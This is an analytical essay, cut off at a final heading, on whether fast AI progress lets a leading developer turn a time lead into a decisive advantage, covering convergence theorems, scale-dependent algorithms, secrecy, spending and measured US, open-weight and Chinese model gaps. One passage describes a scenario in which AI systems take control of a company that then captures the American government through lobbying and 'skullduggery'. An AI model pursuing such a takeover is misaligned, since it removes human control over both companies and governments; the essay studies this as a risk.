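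Theft may also be less useful to a follower when progress is fast. During the Industrial Revolution, a follower who obtained a stolen blueprint had decades to understand it. If the whole lead is only 0.3 years, a rival with the leader's source code might not learn to use it as skilfully as the leader before the lead runs out. However, AI systems could do much of that learning, and they would be getting faster too.

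AI companies keep some of their ideas secret, so an outsider can't simply count the ideas that separate one company from another. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that tests AI models, unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

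Counting ideas would be difficult even with full access, because one idea may be worth a hundred others. Researchers also tend to find the easiest ideas in a field first. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review inferred that each capability would improve in bursts, and distinguished a broad advantage across many capabilities from an overwhelming advantage in one. Kokotajlo replied that if taking over the world requires many capabilities, competitors' bursts might average out.

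### Companies and states

Christiano agreed with part of the original argument. He thought a major world power could plausibly pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He was much more doubtful about companies. A company that keeps its inventions to itself gives up the income from selling them, which it needs to buy computers and to use other companies' inventions. It should therefore grow more slowly than competitors that trade with each other.

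He had made a related argument in the 2014 discussion led by KatjaGrace. A technology is usually more useful the more widely its owner can deploy it, so small groups tend to sell or lease what they invent. He allowed for an exception if the value of different resources changed abruptly. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then hold 90% if its kind of research suddenly became far more valuable than anything else.

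Kokotajlo replied that investors or a rich parent company could support a secretive project for several years, as Google's parent company had supported DeepMind through years of losses. But if the economy were growing extremely fast, an initially rich backer might soon be poor compared with the owners of companies that had been selling their technology. Another participant suggested that a company could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works. This seems the best answer to Christiano. Leading developers already earn money by selling access to models while keeping the weights, and much of the ideas behind them, secret.

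A company also starts out much smaller than a great power. Kokotajlo's 30-year figure came from comparing great powers, which were already a large part of the world. One critic noted that an AI project spending a billion dollars a year was only about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy. Such a project would have to double in size nearly 17 times to match the world's current output, while a state with an eighth of that output would have to double only three times.

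Kokotajlo answered with the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Hernán Cortés had far less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income when he landed, and he ruled it three years later. Participants in the 2014 discussion had already objected to this kind of example, because European diseases and large numbers of local allies contributed much to the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo replied there that an AI could find human allies too.

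In his 2021 review, Kokotajlo imagined a company taking control of the American government rather than fighting it. The company would use AI-assisted lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", probably after AI systems had taken control of the company itself. Christiano's doubts about size are a weaker objection to this route, since the company would be using the state's resources. But the 30-year figure doesn't support it, because we can learn little from warships about how large a lead in persuasion a company would need.

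### From months to multiples

If a leader manages to keep its time lead constant, faster progress turns that same time lead into a larger lead in capability. This is easiest to see with the *time horizon*, a measure of AI capability that Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they usually take a skilled human.

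METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days, or about seven months, for the best models' time horizons between 2019 and 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. If two developers follow the same trend, one behind the other, the ratio between their time horizons is

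ratio = 2^(*L*/*D*)

where *L* is the time lead and *D* is the doubling time, both in months. The formula gives these ratios:

| Time lead | Ratio if horizons double every 7 months | Ratio if horizons double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10.1 |

Suppose the leader's model can handle tasks that take a person 24 hours. A follower six months behind could handle tasks of about 13 hours at the slower pace of progress and less than 8 hours at the faster one. The gap between the models is wider at the faster pace, but an observer who measured only the time lead would miss this, because the lead is six months in both cases.

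Faster progress may shorten the time lead as well, as it did in Kokotajlo's example of public research. If the lead fell from six months to about three while the doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.6, the capability ratio would stay at 1.8. The ratio grows only if the lead shrinks proportionally less than the doubling time.

The two developers may also accelerate by different amounts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If its rivals have sped up equally, a constant time lead now covers about twice as much progress. If they have sped up less, the time lead is growing, and a lead that speeds up its owner's research could keep widening.

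### How far to trust the ratios

The doubling time appears to be more reliable than the time horizons themselves. METR estimates how long a task takes from the times of people who completed it successfully, and its original analysis treats that estimate as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in these estimates and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% error either way in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the ratio for a six-month lead between about 2.9 and 3.6.

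The time horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. An error that multiplied every model's time horizon by the same factor would not change the ratio between two models' horizons, so comparing models is safer than stating what either model can do. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, and if it had, the doubling time might change too.

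A ratio of 3.2 is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The same ratio may represent a much larger advantage at some stages of progress than at others.

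*General capability* (Lewis 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has a good scale, meaning one on which each extra unit represents the same amount of improvement. Measuring a lead in time largely avoids this problem, because the dates on which two developers reached the same level don't depend on the scale. But those dates show only past lags. Estimating how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level requires a forecast of how fast the follower will improve.

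The size of a measured lead also depends on which tasks are tested. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers have deliberately trained their models to improve. It did not find the same acceleration on a fourth measure, which gave models no access to external tools, although there was too little early data to be sure. A leader's advantage may be growing quickly in programming but holding much steadier in military planning or persuasion.

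### Time to use a lead

A time lead also limits how long the leader has to act. Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail* suggests that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could bring a military advantage as decisive as the American-led coalition's over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. In its scenario, the military progress of the 20th century happens in less than a decade, so each year of lead would be worth at least ten years of ordinary progress. However, the coalition already had its aircraft and guided weapons, and it spent months moving its forces into place before attacking. It also faced an opponent without nuclear weapons and did not try to rule the world.

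A six-month lead when time horizons double every seven months gives about the same capability ratio as a three-month lead when they double every 3.6 months, but the leader in the second case has only half as long to use it. The shorter time may not matter for a cyberattack that AI can prepare and carry out in days. It matters much more if the leader has to build factories, produce weapons and occupy territory, because those tasks may not speed up as much as AI research does. Wu's requirement that a gap last long enough to be used could therefore become harder to meet as progress accelerates, even if the leader's advantage in capability stays the same.

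## Whether general AI progress narrows or widens gaps

A better chip or training method usually makes AI cheaper for many developers at once. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance, so the developers with the largest budgets reach new levels first.

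Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. A student could then afford training that had previously required a research budget. But anyone with $1,000 could buy 200 times as much training and use it for something harder.

Pilz and colleagues describe a scenario in which a model gains capability X once its performance passes a certain level. A large company reaches that level first, then a smaller company, and finally an individual. By the time the individual has X, the large company has gone far beyond it. Everyone's absolute capability has risen and their order is the same, but the scenario does not specify whether the gaps between them have grown.

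Pilz and colleagues expect gaps to narrow where performance has a ceiling. Software could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget could improve accuracy very little. They expect gaps to widen when leaders raise their spending faster than others or keep discoveries to themselves. OpenAI, for example, spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

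Estimates of how fast access spreads vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year. For training, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that it falls about 60-fold a year for capabilities that some model has already reached. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds an improvement of only about 1.6 times a year when training data and model size stay fixed.

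Better data probably explains part of the difference. Some of that data comes from *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI mentions DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities while using 3% of the training compute. A follower that catches up this way needs a leader to learn from, so catching up quickly doesn't show that it could overtake the leader.

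### The argument for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that progress will eventually bring a developer with a small fixed budget close to the *frontier developers*, whose models are among the most capable at the time. They measure performance by *loss*, a language model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Loss falls as *effective compute* rises, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms and data:

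*L* = *L*₀ + *AC*^(−*α*)

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is effective compute, and *A* and *α* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. *L*₀ is the error that no model can remove, because human text is partly unpredictable.

Better hardware and algorithms help both developers, but the frontier developer also spends more every year. Suppose both start with effective compute *C*₀. Each year it grows by a factor of *a* for the fixed-budget developer and by a larger factor, *b*, for the frontier developer. After *t* years, the gap in loss is

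*A*(*aᵗC*₀)^(−*α*) − *A*(*bᵗC*₀)^(−*α*)

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by a factor of 2.8. Together these multiply the effective compute available on a fixed budget by about 3.9 a year (*a*). A frontier developer whose spending also grows by a factor of 3.6 a year gets about 14 times more effective compute each year (*b*). The frontier developer's loss falls faster, but both developers' loss terms shrink towards zero, so the gap between them must eventually shrink too.

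At first, though, the gap grows. It is largest after

ln(ln *b*/ln *a*)/(*α* ln(*b*/*a*))

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. With *α* at 0.155, that is about 3.3 years after the two developers had equal budgets. An older estimate of *α*, 0.057, would delay the peak to nine or ten years.

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate what a small gap in loss means by asking how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts human text better. If the observer accepts a 5% chance of being wrong, the average number of tokens (words or parts of words) needed is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. A gap of 0.1 takes about 27 tokens to detect, and a gap of 0.01 takes about 265.

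They also name some cases their argument might not cover. Arithmetic makes up so little of human text that learning it barely changes the average loss, yet it matters a lot to anyone who needs a calculation. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, can teach skills that human text doesn't contain. And in a competitive game, a slightly better player may win most of the time.

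### Which gaps close

The same three researchers and two others took up these doubts a year later. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask which measures of performance lead to convergence when one developer's effective compute keeps growing faster than another's. They write performance as a smooth function *P*(*C*) that never falls as effective compute rises. The gap closes if

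*P*(*bᵗC*₀) − *P*(*aᵗC*₀) → 0 as *t* → ∞

for every starting point *C*₀ and every pair of growth factors with *b* > *a* > 1. They call a metric "meek" if the gap closes in this way and "mighty" if it doesn't.

The first theorem concerns a *bounded metric*, which has a ceiling, such as a benchmark scored from 0 to 100. On any such metric, both developers' scores keep rising towards the same limit, so the gap between them eventually disappears, however large it was along the way.

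An *unbounded metric* has no ceiling. For these, Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap closes if and only if

*P*(*C*)/log log *C* → 0 as *C* → ∞

In words, performance must grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The theorem also requires that the slope of *P* plotted against log log *C* eventually only rises or only falls.

The double logarithm grows extraordinarily slowly. In base ten, it is 1 when *C* is 10¹⁰ and reaches 2 only when *C* is 10¹⁰⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It marks the boundary because taking the logarithm of *aᵗ* and *bᵗ* gives *t* log *a* and *t* log *b*, which keep a fixed ratio. Taking the logarithm again turns that fixed ratio into a fixed difference. The following forms of growth show what happens on either side of the boundary:

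| How performance grows with effective compute | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|
| Towards a ceiling | Closes eventually |
| √(log log *C*) | Closes, very slowly |
| log log *C* | Approaches a constant |
| log *C* | Grows by about the same amount each year |
| *C*^*α*, with *α* above 0 | Grows exponentially |

Almost no real metric without a ceiling would grow as slowly as the second row requires, so in practice the question is usually whether the metric has a ceiling.

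The theorems are about differences in performance, and ratios can behave differently. If performance is log *C* and *b* is the square of *a*, the ratio of the leader's score to the follower's approaches 2, while the difference keeps growing.

### Two verdicts on the same developers

In a hypothetical example close to these estimates, *α* is 0.154, and effective compute grows 16-fold a year for the leader and 4-fold for the follower. Both start with a loss of 1, excluding the part that no model can remove, and with models that have a 50% success rate on ten-minute tasks.

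Fogelson and colleagues use a simple model of long tasks to link loss to task length. A task has *n* steps, the AI system fails each step with probability *ε*, and a single failure ruins the task. The system has an even chance of success when (1 − *ε*)ⁿ = 0.5, which makes *n* about 0.69/*ε*. An error rate of 1% allows about 69 steps, and a rate of 0.1% allows about 690. If the error rate falls in proportion to the loss, halving the loss doubles the length of task that the system can complete.

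| Years | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Gap in loss | Follower's task length | Leader's task length | Ratio of task lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.808 | 0.652 | 0.16 | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.527 | 0.278 | 0.25 | 19 minutes | 36 minutes | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.118 | 0.014 | 0.10 | 85 minutes | 715 minutes | 8.5 |

The gap in loss peaks at 0.25 after a little over three years and then shrinks, while the ratio of task lengths keeps growing. Both measures are calculated from the same two losses. In year 10, the follower's loss is 0.10 higher than the leader's, but the ratio of the two losses means that the follower makes 8.5 times as many errors.

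The leader's lead in time also grows. Its compute grows 16-fold each year and the follower's grows 4-fold, so the follower needs two years to match one year of the leader's growth. After ten years, the follower needs another ten to reach the leader's present position, even though the gap in loss is smaller than it was after the first year. A follower can therefore converge with the leader on a bounded metric while falling further behind in time.

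These numbers depend heavily on the simple model of a task. AI agents can often notice and correct a mistake, and some mistakes make later ones more likely, so task length is not necessarily inversely proportional to loss.

Benchmark performance can also be measured on an unbounded scale. A model that answers 99% of questions correctly scores almost as well as one that answers 99.9%, but it makes ten times as many errors. Fogelson and colleagues suggest counting the "nines of reliability", which would give these models two nines and three nines. At their estimate of *α*, halving the errors takes about 90 times the compute. The number of nines rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so the leader's advantage in nines keeps growing even as both scores approach 100%.

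The right measure depends on how the model will be used. Someone who checks an AI's work every hour cares about its success rate on one-hour tasks, and will eventually find a cheap model nearly as good as an expensive one. The difference between the two models will continue to matter to someone who wants to leave an AI working alone for as long as possible.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's time-horizon data. They imagine a developer that matched GPT-4 in March 2023 and never increased its budget, while the frontier's time horizon kept doubling every seven months. By their formulas, the frontier's advantage in success rate on four-minute tasks peaks in 2025 at about 10 percentage points. On one-hour tasks it peaks in late 2026 at about 34 points, and on four-hour tasks around the start of 2028 at about 47 points. The dates are only illustrative, particularly since the doubling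 time has fallen to about half of what they assumed. But the pattern explains how a follower can catch up on every test and still never be level, because whenever it masters one length of task, the leader is ahead on a longer one.

### Beating a person and beating a rival

Chess offers a similar choice of measures. The Bradley–Terry model assigns each player a strength, and a player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the two players' combined strength. This is the ratio form of the contest success function with *m* equal to 1. The Elo ratings that Kokotajlo borrowed to compare armies are the same strengths on a logarithmic scale.

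Suppose a human champion has a strength of 1, a follower's chess program 100 and the leader's program 1,000. The programs beat the champion 99.0% and 99.9% of the time, a gap of 0.9 percentage points, and the leader's program beats the follower's in 91% of their games. If the follower's program improves to 10,000 and the leader's to 1,000,000, the gap between their win rates against the champion falls to 0.01 points, but the leader's program beats the follower's 99% of the time.

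A chess program's win rate against a fixed human opponent measures its absolute capability, and its win rate against a rival program measures its relative power. A cheap phone can now defeat a world champion, so a person who only wants to do that has no reason to pay for anything better. But being able to beat a human champion doesn't protect the owner of the weaker program from losing to the leader's program. The contest between the two programs is usually the relevant one for judging dominance.

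Playing strength seems to grow with training compute in the way the theorems require for a lasting gap. Fogelson and colleagues cite studies of Hex, Pentago and Connect Four in which Elo ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Ratings can't rise forever in a game that someone can play perfectly, and where draws are possible, two nearly perfect players may draw almost every game. Ratings also level off as a program gets more computing power during play. A metric with no maximum in theory may therefore still have one in practice.

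Nobody knows whether anything like perfect play exists in war, politics or persuasion. It does exist in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, because a defender who has found every flaw can do no better. A large and permanent advantage seems more likely in contests where each side can keep inventing moves the other has not seen.

### When only first place counts

Suppose a government awards a contract to whichever model scores highest on a test. If the test ranks the models correctly, the leader wins the whole contract, however close the follower's score is. The framework of Fogelson and colleagues doesn't cover such rewards, because *P*(*C*) depends on one developer's compute and the reward depends on every developer's.

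Chance can make such a contest more even. If the buyer asks each model 100 independent questions and breaks ties at random, a model that is right 99.9% of the time will beat one that is right 99% of the time in about 78% of contests. If the models improve to 99.99% and 99.9%, the better one wins only about 54% of the time. A shrinking gap in accuracy therefore helps the follower when the test is noisy, though a longer test would restore the leader's advantage.

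Pilz and colleagues mention financial trading, where a slightly faster firm can take a profit before anyone else, and lawsuits, where the aim is to defeat the other side's argument. If a war or a race to disable a rival's AI worked like this, a small remaining gap could matter a great deal. But advocates of racing would still need to show that the better system wins reliably, since luck, geography and numbers also affect most conflicts.

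### Algorithms that help large models more

The calculations so far assume that a better algorithm multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models with older and newer methods. It compared the LSTM, a leading design for language models until about 2017, with the Transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

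Algorithmic progress of this kind is *scale-dependent*, because its value rises with compute. Most of the other changes tested, such as newer ways of encoding word positions, gave gains of less than twofold, and as a group these gains did not grow with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated their results to about 10²² operations, the compute used by leading models in 2023, and estimated that algorithms at that scale had become 3,360 times as efficient as the LSTM. Two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale: the switch to the Transformer and a better way of dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. A developer limited to 10¹⁶ operations would have gained a factor of about 20 from the same years of research.

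*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) reports a smaller set of experiments that supports the same conclusion. Three improvements that work at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5, whereas published estimates for the Transformer range from 10 to 50 at large scale. Researchers with little compute may also miss the most valuable ideas, because some of them don't help a small model or even make it worse.

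The extrapolation is the weakest part of this evidence. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so applying their results to frontier models means extrapolating across five or more orders of magnitude. The study also included no experiments on training data. AI capabilities improved in the year before Epoch AI's article although training compute grew little, and better data explains that more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a test for scale dependence that compares capability gains at different fixed compute budgets, but leaves the test to future work.

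Later research suggests that the gains from some advances depend on compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their network for each word. *On the Origin* had counted this as a fixed twofold gain, but the newer studies estimate the gain at 7 and 20 times and find that it rises with compute. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning works much better in large models, though the evidence is thin. Filtering the training data may instead favor smaller compute budgets. One study that Forethought cites found that it helps when compute is limited but hurts when compute is plentiful.

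Scale-dependent progress probably widens the gap between individuals and companies more than the gaps between companies. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with restricted access to advanced chips, trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for the largest version of Llama 3.1. According to Josephson, DeepSeek's most valuable methods were scale-dependent. Its budget was small only by frontier standards and was large enough to benefit from them.

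Progress of this kind has the same effect as a higher growth factor for the leader, so it changes the size of the gaps but not which ones close. If it raised the leader's growth in the earlier example from 16 times a year to 32, the gap in loss after ten years would grow only slightly, from 0.10 to 0.11, but the ratio of task lengths would almost triple, from 8.5 to about 25.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider a more extreme possibility. Researchers usually assume that

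capability = algorithms × compute

but it might be closer to

capability = (the smaller of algorithms and compute) × compute

Suppose everyone's algorithms have a quality of 1,000, the leader has 1,000 units of compute, and the follower has 10. Under the usual assumption, their capabilities are 1,000,000 and 10,000, a ratio of 100. Under the extreme assumption, the follower's capability is only 10 × 10 = 100, so the ratio is 10,000. Better algorithms no longer help the follower. Cheaper hardware still helps, so gaps on bounded metrics would close eventually, but much more slowly.

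Algorithms may favour large models only because the researchers developing them kept building larger models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers facing a long-term shortage of compute might find methods that suit smaller training runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent. If so, the past bias towards scale would be a poor guide to the prospects of, for example, a country under export controls.

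### Secret methods

Followers benefit from an algorithm only if they learn about it. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 four years later. Such knowledge now spreads mainly when employees change companies, when it leaks, or when someone else makes the same discovery.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much private methods matter. It divides the differences in benchmark scores among 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 into the effects of compute, shared progress, the company and the individual model. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The best model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best one near the start, while shared algorithmic progress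 was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

Private methods mattered more for small models. Some companies needed up to 61 times less compute than small developers to reach the same score. Two models from the same developer could also differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40. Private methods therefore seem to have helped some companies make good small models more than they helped leaders stay ahead.

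This may have changed since March 2025. Mertens and colleagues estimated compute from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, which misses much of the compute developers now use for reinforcement learning. Their main benchmark also has a maximum score, so it may understate the advantage of the best models.

In the earlier example, secrecy would slow the follower's growth. If the follower's effective compute only doubled each year while the leader's still grew 16-fold, the gap in loss would peak at 0.47 after about four years. After ten years it would still be 0.33, about three times as large as without secrecy. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that secrecy can't keep a gap on a bounded metric open forever unless shared progress stops completely. They say the same of export controls on chips, which delay a rival on such metrics without stopping it. But a ten-year delay could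 be long enough for the leader to do whatever it wanted with its lead.

### Slower growth in spending

The leader's effective compute grows faster than the follower's mainly because the leader keeps spending more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion.

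That pace can't last long. Three more years of it would take Anthropic's spending to about $2.6 trillion a year, and six would take it past the output of the world economy. The theorems describe what happens as time goes to infinity, so applying them requires an assumption about how spending grows after that pace ends.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that their classification still holds under one kind of slowdown. If compute grows as a power of time, *tᵃ* for the follower and *tᵇ* for the leader, gaps close on exactly the same metrics. They take longer to close because both developers approach the ceiling more slowly.

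The result is different if the leader's spending stops growing, so that both developers' effective compute rises at the same rate. Suppose this happens after three years in the earlier example, when the leader has 64 times the follower's compute. By year 10, the gap in loss falls to 0.06 instead of 0.10, and the ratio of task lengths stays at 1.9 instead of reaching 8.5. This fits a finding in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that halting the growth in investment after five years makes little difference to the gap in loss. The halt makes a large difference on an unbounded metric such as task length.

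Differences in spending growth between two frontier developers have a much smaller effect. If Anthropic's compute quadrupled each year for three years while OpenAI's tripled, Anthropic's compute relative to OpenAI's would grow by a factor of about 2.4. With the example's exponent, the length of tasks its models can do would grow by only about 14% relative to OpenAI's. The very large ratios appear when one developer raises its budget for years and the other never does. A developer whose budget never grows is more like a university or a hobbyist than a rival company or state.

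Whether spending keeps growing depends partly on which metrics customers care about. If most need only a good enough model, cheap models will eventually satisfy them, and a frontier developer will struggle to earn back the cost of the next training run. The gap in compute would then shrink as well. Fogelson and colleagues therefore regard revenue as an especially important measure of AI capability. However, a government that wanted military superiority could keep paying after ordinary customers had stopped.

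## Measured gaps between leading and trailing developers

In November 2026, the released models of the top two American companies were about a week apart. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Estimates of the lag for Chinese models ranged from about four to nine months. These figures depend heavily on the test, and two tests of Chinese models gave opposite results on whether their gap with American ones was growing.

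### The top companies

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By 17 November OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the index. However, Willison (2026), a software developer who reviews new models, noted that GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower on various benchmarks.

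Differences of a few points may not be real. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in late 2025, Epoch AI gave an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than the five-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

The order at the top has also changed more than once. In a November 2026 comment on the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist separated the ECI record by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and it led for a while. Anthropic's rate doubled in the same way in late 2025, from a slightly higher starting point, and it caught up. nostalgebraist suspects that the same kind of training gave both companies the same boost about a year apart. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, nearly all insiders agreed by early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled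 ahead in the areas that mattered, especially coding.

Release dates don't reliably show how advanced companies' internal models are. OpenAI's own November figures include an internal model that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, places a clear step beyond GPT-6.2. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders also wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". A company that waits longer before releasing will look further behind than it is. The true lead in November could therefore have been several months in either direction.

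### Open-weight and closed models

Outsiders can measure the gap between open and closed models more often, because developers release open models frequently and anyone can test them. Epoch AI has measured it for general capability and, in *Open-weight models*, for particular skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI Safety Institute measured the gap in cyber capabilities. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) estimates the gap using the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

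| Date | Who measured it | What they measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability (ECI) | 3 months, or about 7 points |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability (ECI) | 4 months, or 8 points |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | General capability (Artificial Analysis) | 3.4 months, for one model |
| August 2026 | AI Safety Institute | Cyber capabilities | 4–7 months |
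| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

The later rows have longer lags, but they mostly concern particular skills, so they don't show that the general gap doubled. The two ECI figures can be compared with each other, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change between them as a slight widening. The cyber figures are probably the most useful in the table for judging who could dominate whom, and the two evaluators roughly agree on them.

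A lag in months also depends on the day one measures it. The method of yaroslavvb is

lag = *D* − *T*

where *D* is the release date of an open model and *T* is the earliest date on which a closed model had scored at least as high. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51 and so matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But an open model is never more up to date than on its release day. If a new one appeared every three months and each was 3.4 months behind at release, the best open model would be 6.4 months behind just before the next release, and 4.9 months behind on average.

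When GLM-5.2 scored 51, the best closed model already scored 60, so the 3.4-month figure is not a forecast of when an open model will reach the frontier.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as a single distance, because that hides which capabilities open models cover. The Artificial Analysis index averages about ten tests, so an open model could match a closed one on most of them and still be far behind on the one that matters to a particular user or enemy.

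### The United States and China

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, found that the top American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The figures came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo-style ratings, in which only the difference between two models' ratings predicts which will win.

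A percentage lead in such a rating is hard to interpret. If the Chinese model is rated 1,300, a 9.3% lead is 121 points, and the American model should win about 67% of the votes. A 1.7% lead is 22 points, or about 53% of the votes. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the 1.7% lead to about 1% without changing either prediction. Voters' preference for American models still clearly faded, from about two-thirds of the votes to little more than half.

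Later estimates of the US–China gap vary by source. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put it at 9% in May 2026 and a record-low 6% in June, after an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reported that the gap had fallen to around 3%.

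On the Artificial Analysis index, by contrast, the gap widened. 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts it at 4 points in January and 18 points on 8 December. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with a score of 47, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, a shortfall of 28% compared with the newspaper's figure of 3% two months earlier.

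Part of the gap's growth since January comes from a change in the index. Its newest version gives 60% of its weight to questions that are not public and 55% to complex tasks that a model carries out as an agent, and Chinese models do worse on these. But the gap also grew from 12 to 18 points on the new version alone, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one in a little over a month. The new version also doesn't explain the whole disagreement with Bloomberg Intelligence. On the version in use in mid-June, GLM-5.2 was already nine points, or 15%, behind Claude Fable 5, while Bloomberg's figure for that month was a record-low 6%.

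The evidence for a widening gap seems stronger. Developers can train on public test questions or very similar ones, and scores bunch together near a test's maximum. Both problems are smaller on long agent tasks with hidden questions. Still, the gap's six-point growth in five weeks came mostly from a burst of American releases, and a few good Chinese releases could reverse some of it.

Estimates of the gap in months have also diverged. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls on chips, China's immature chip technology and a crackdown on copying American models.

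### Why resources differ more than results

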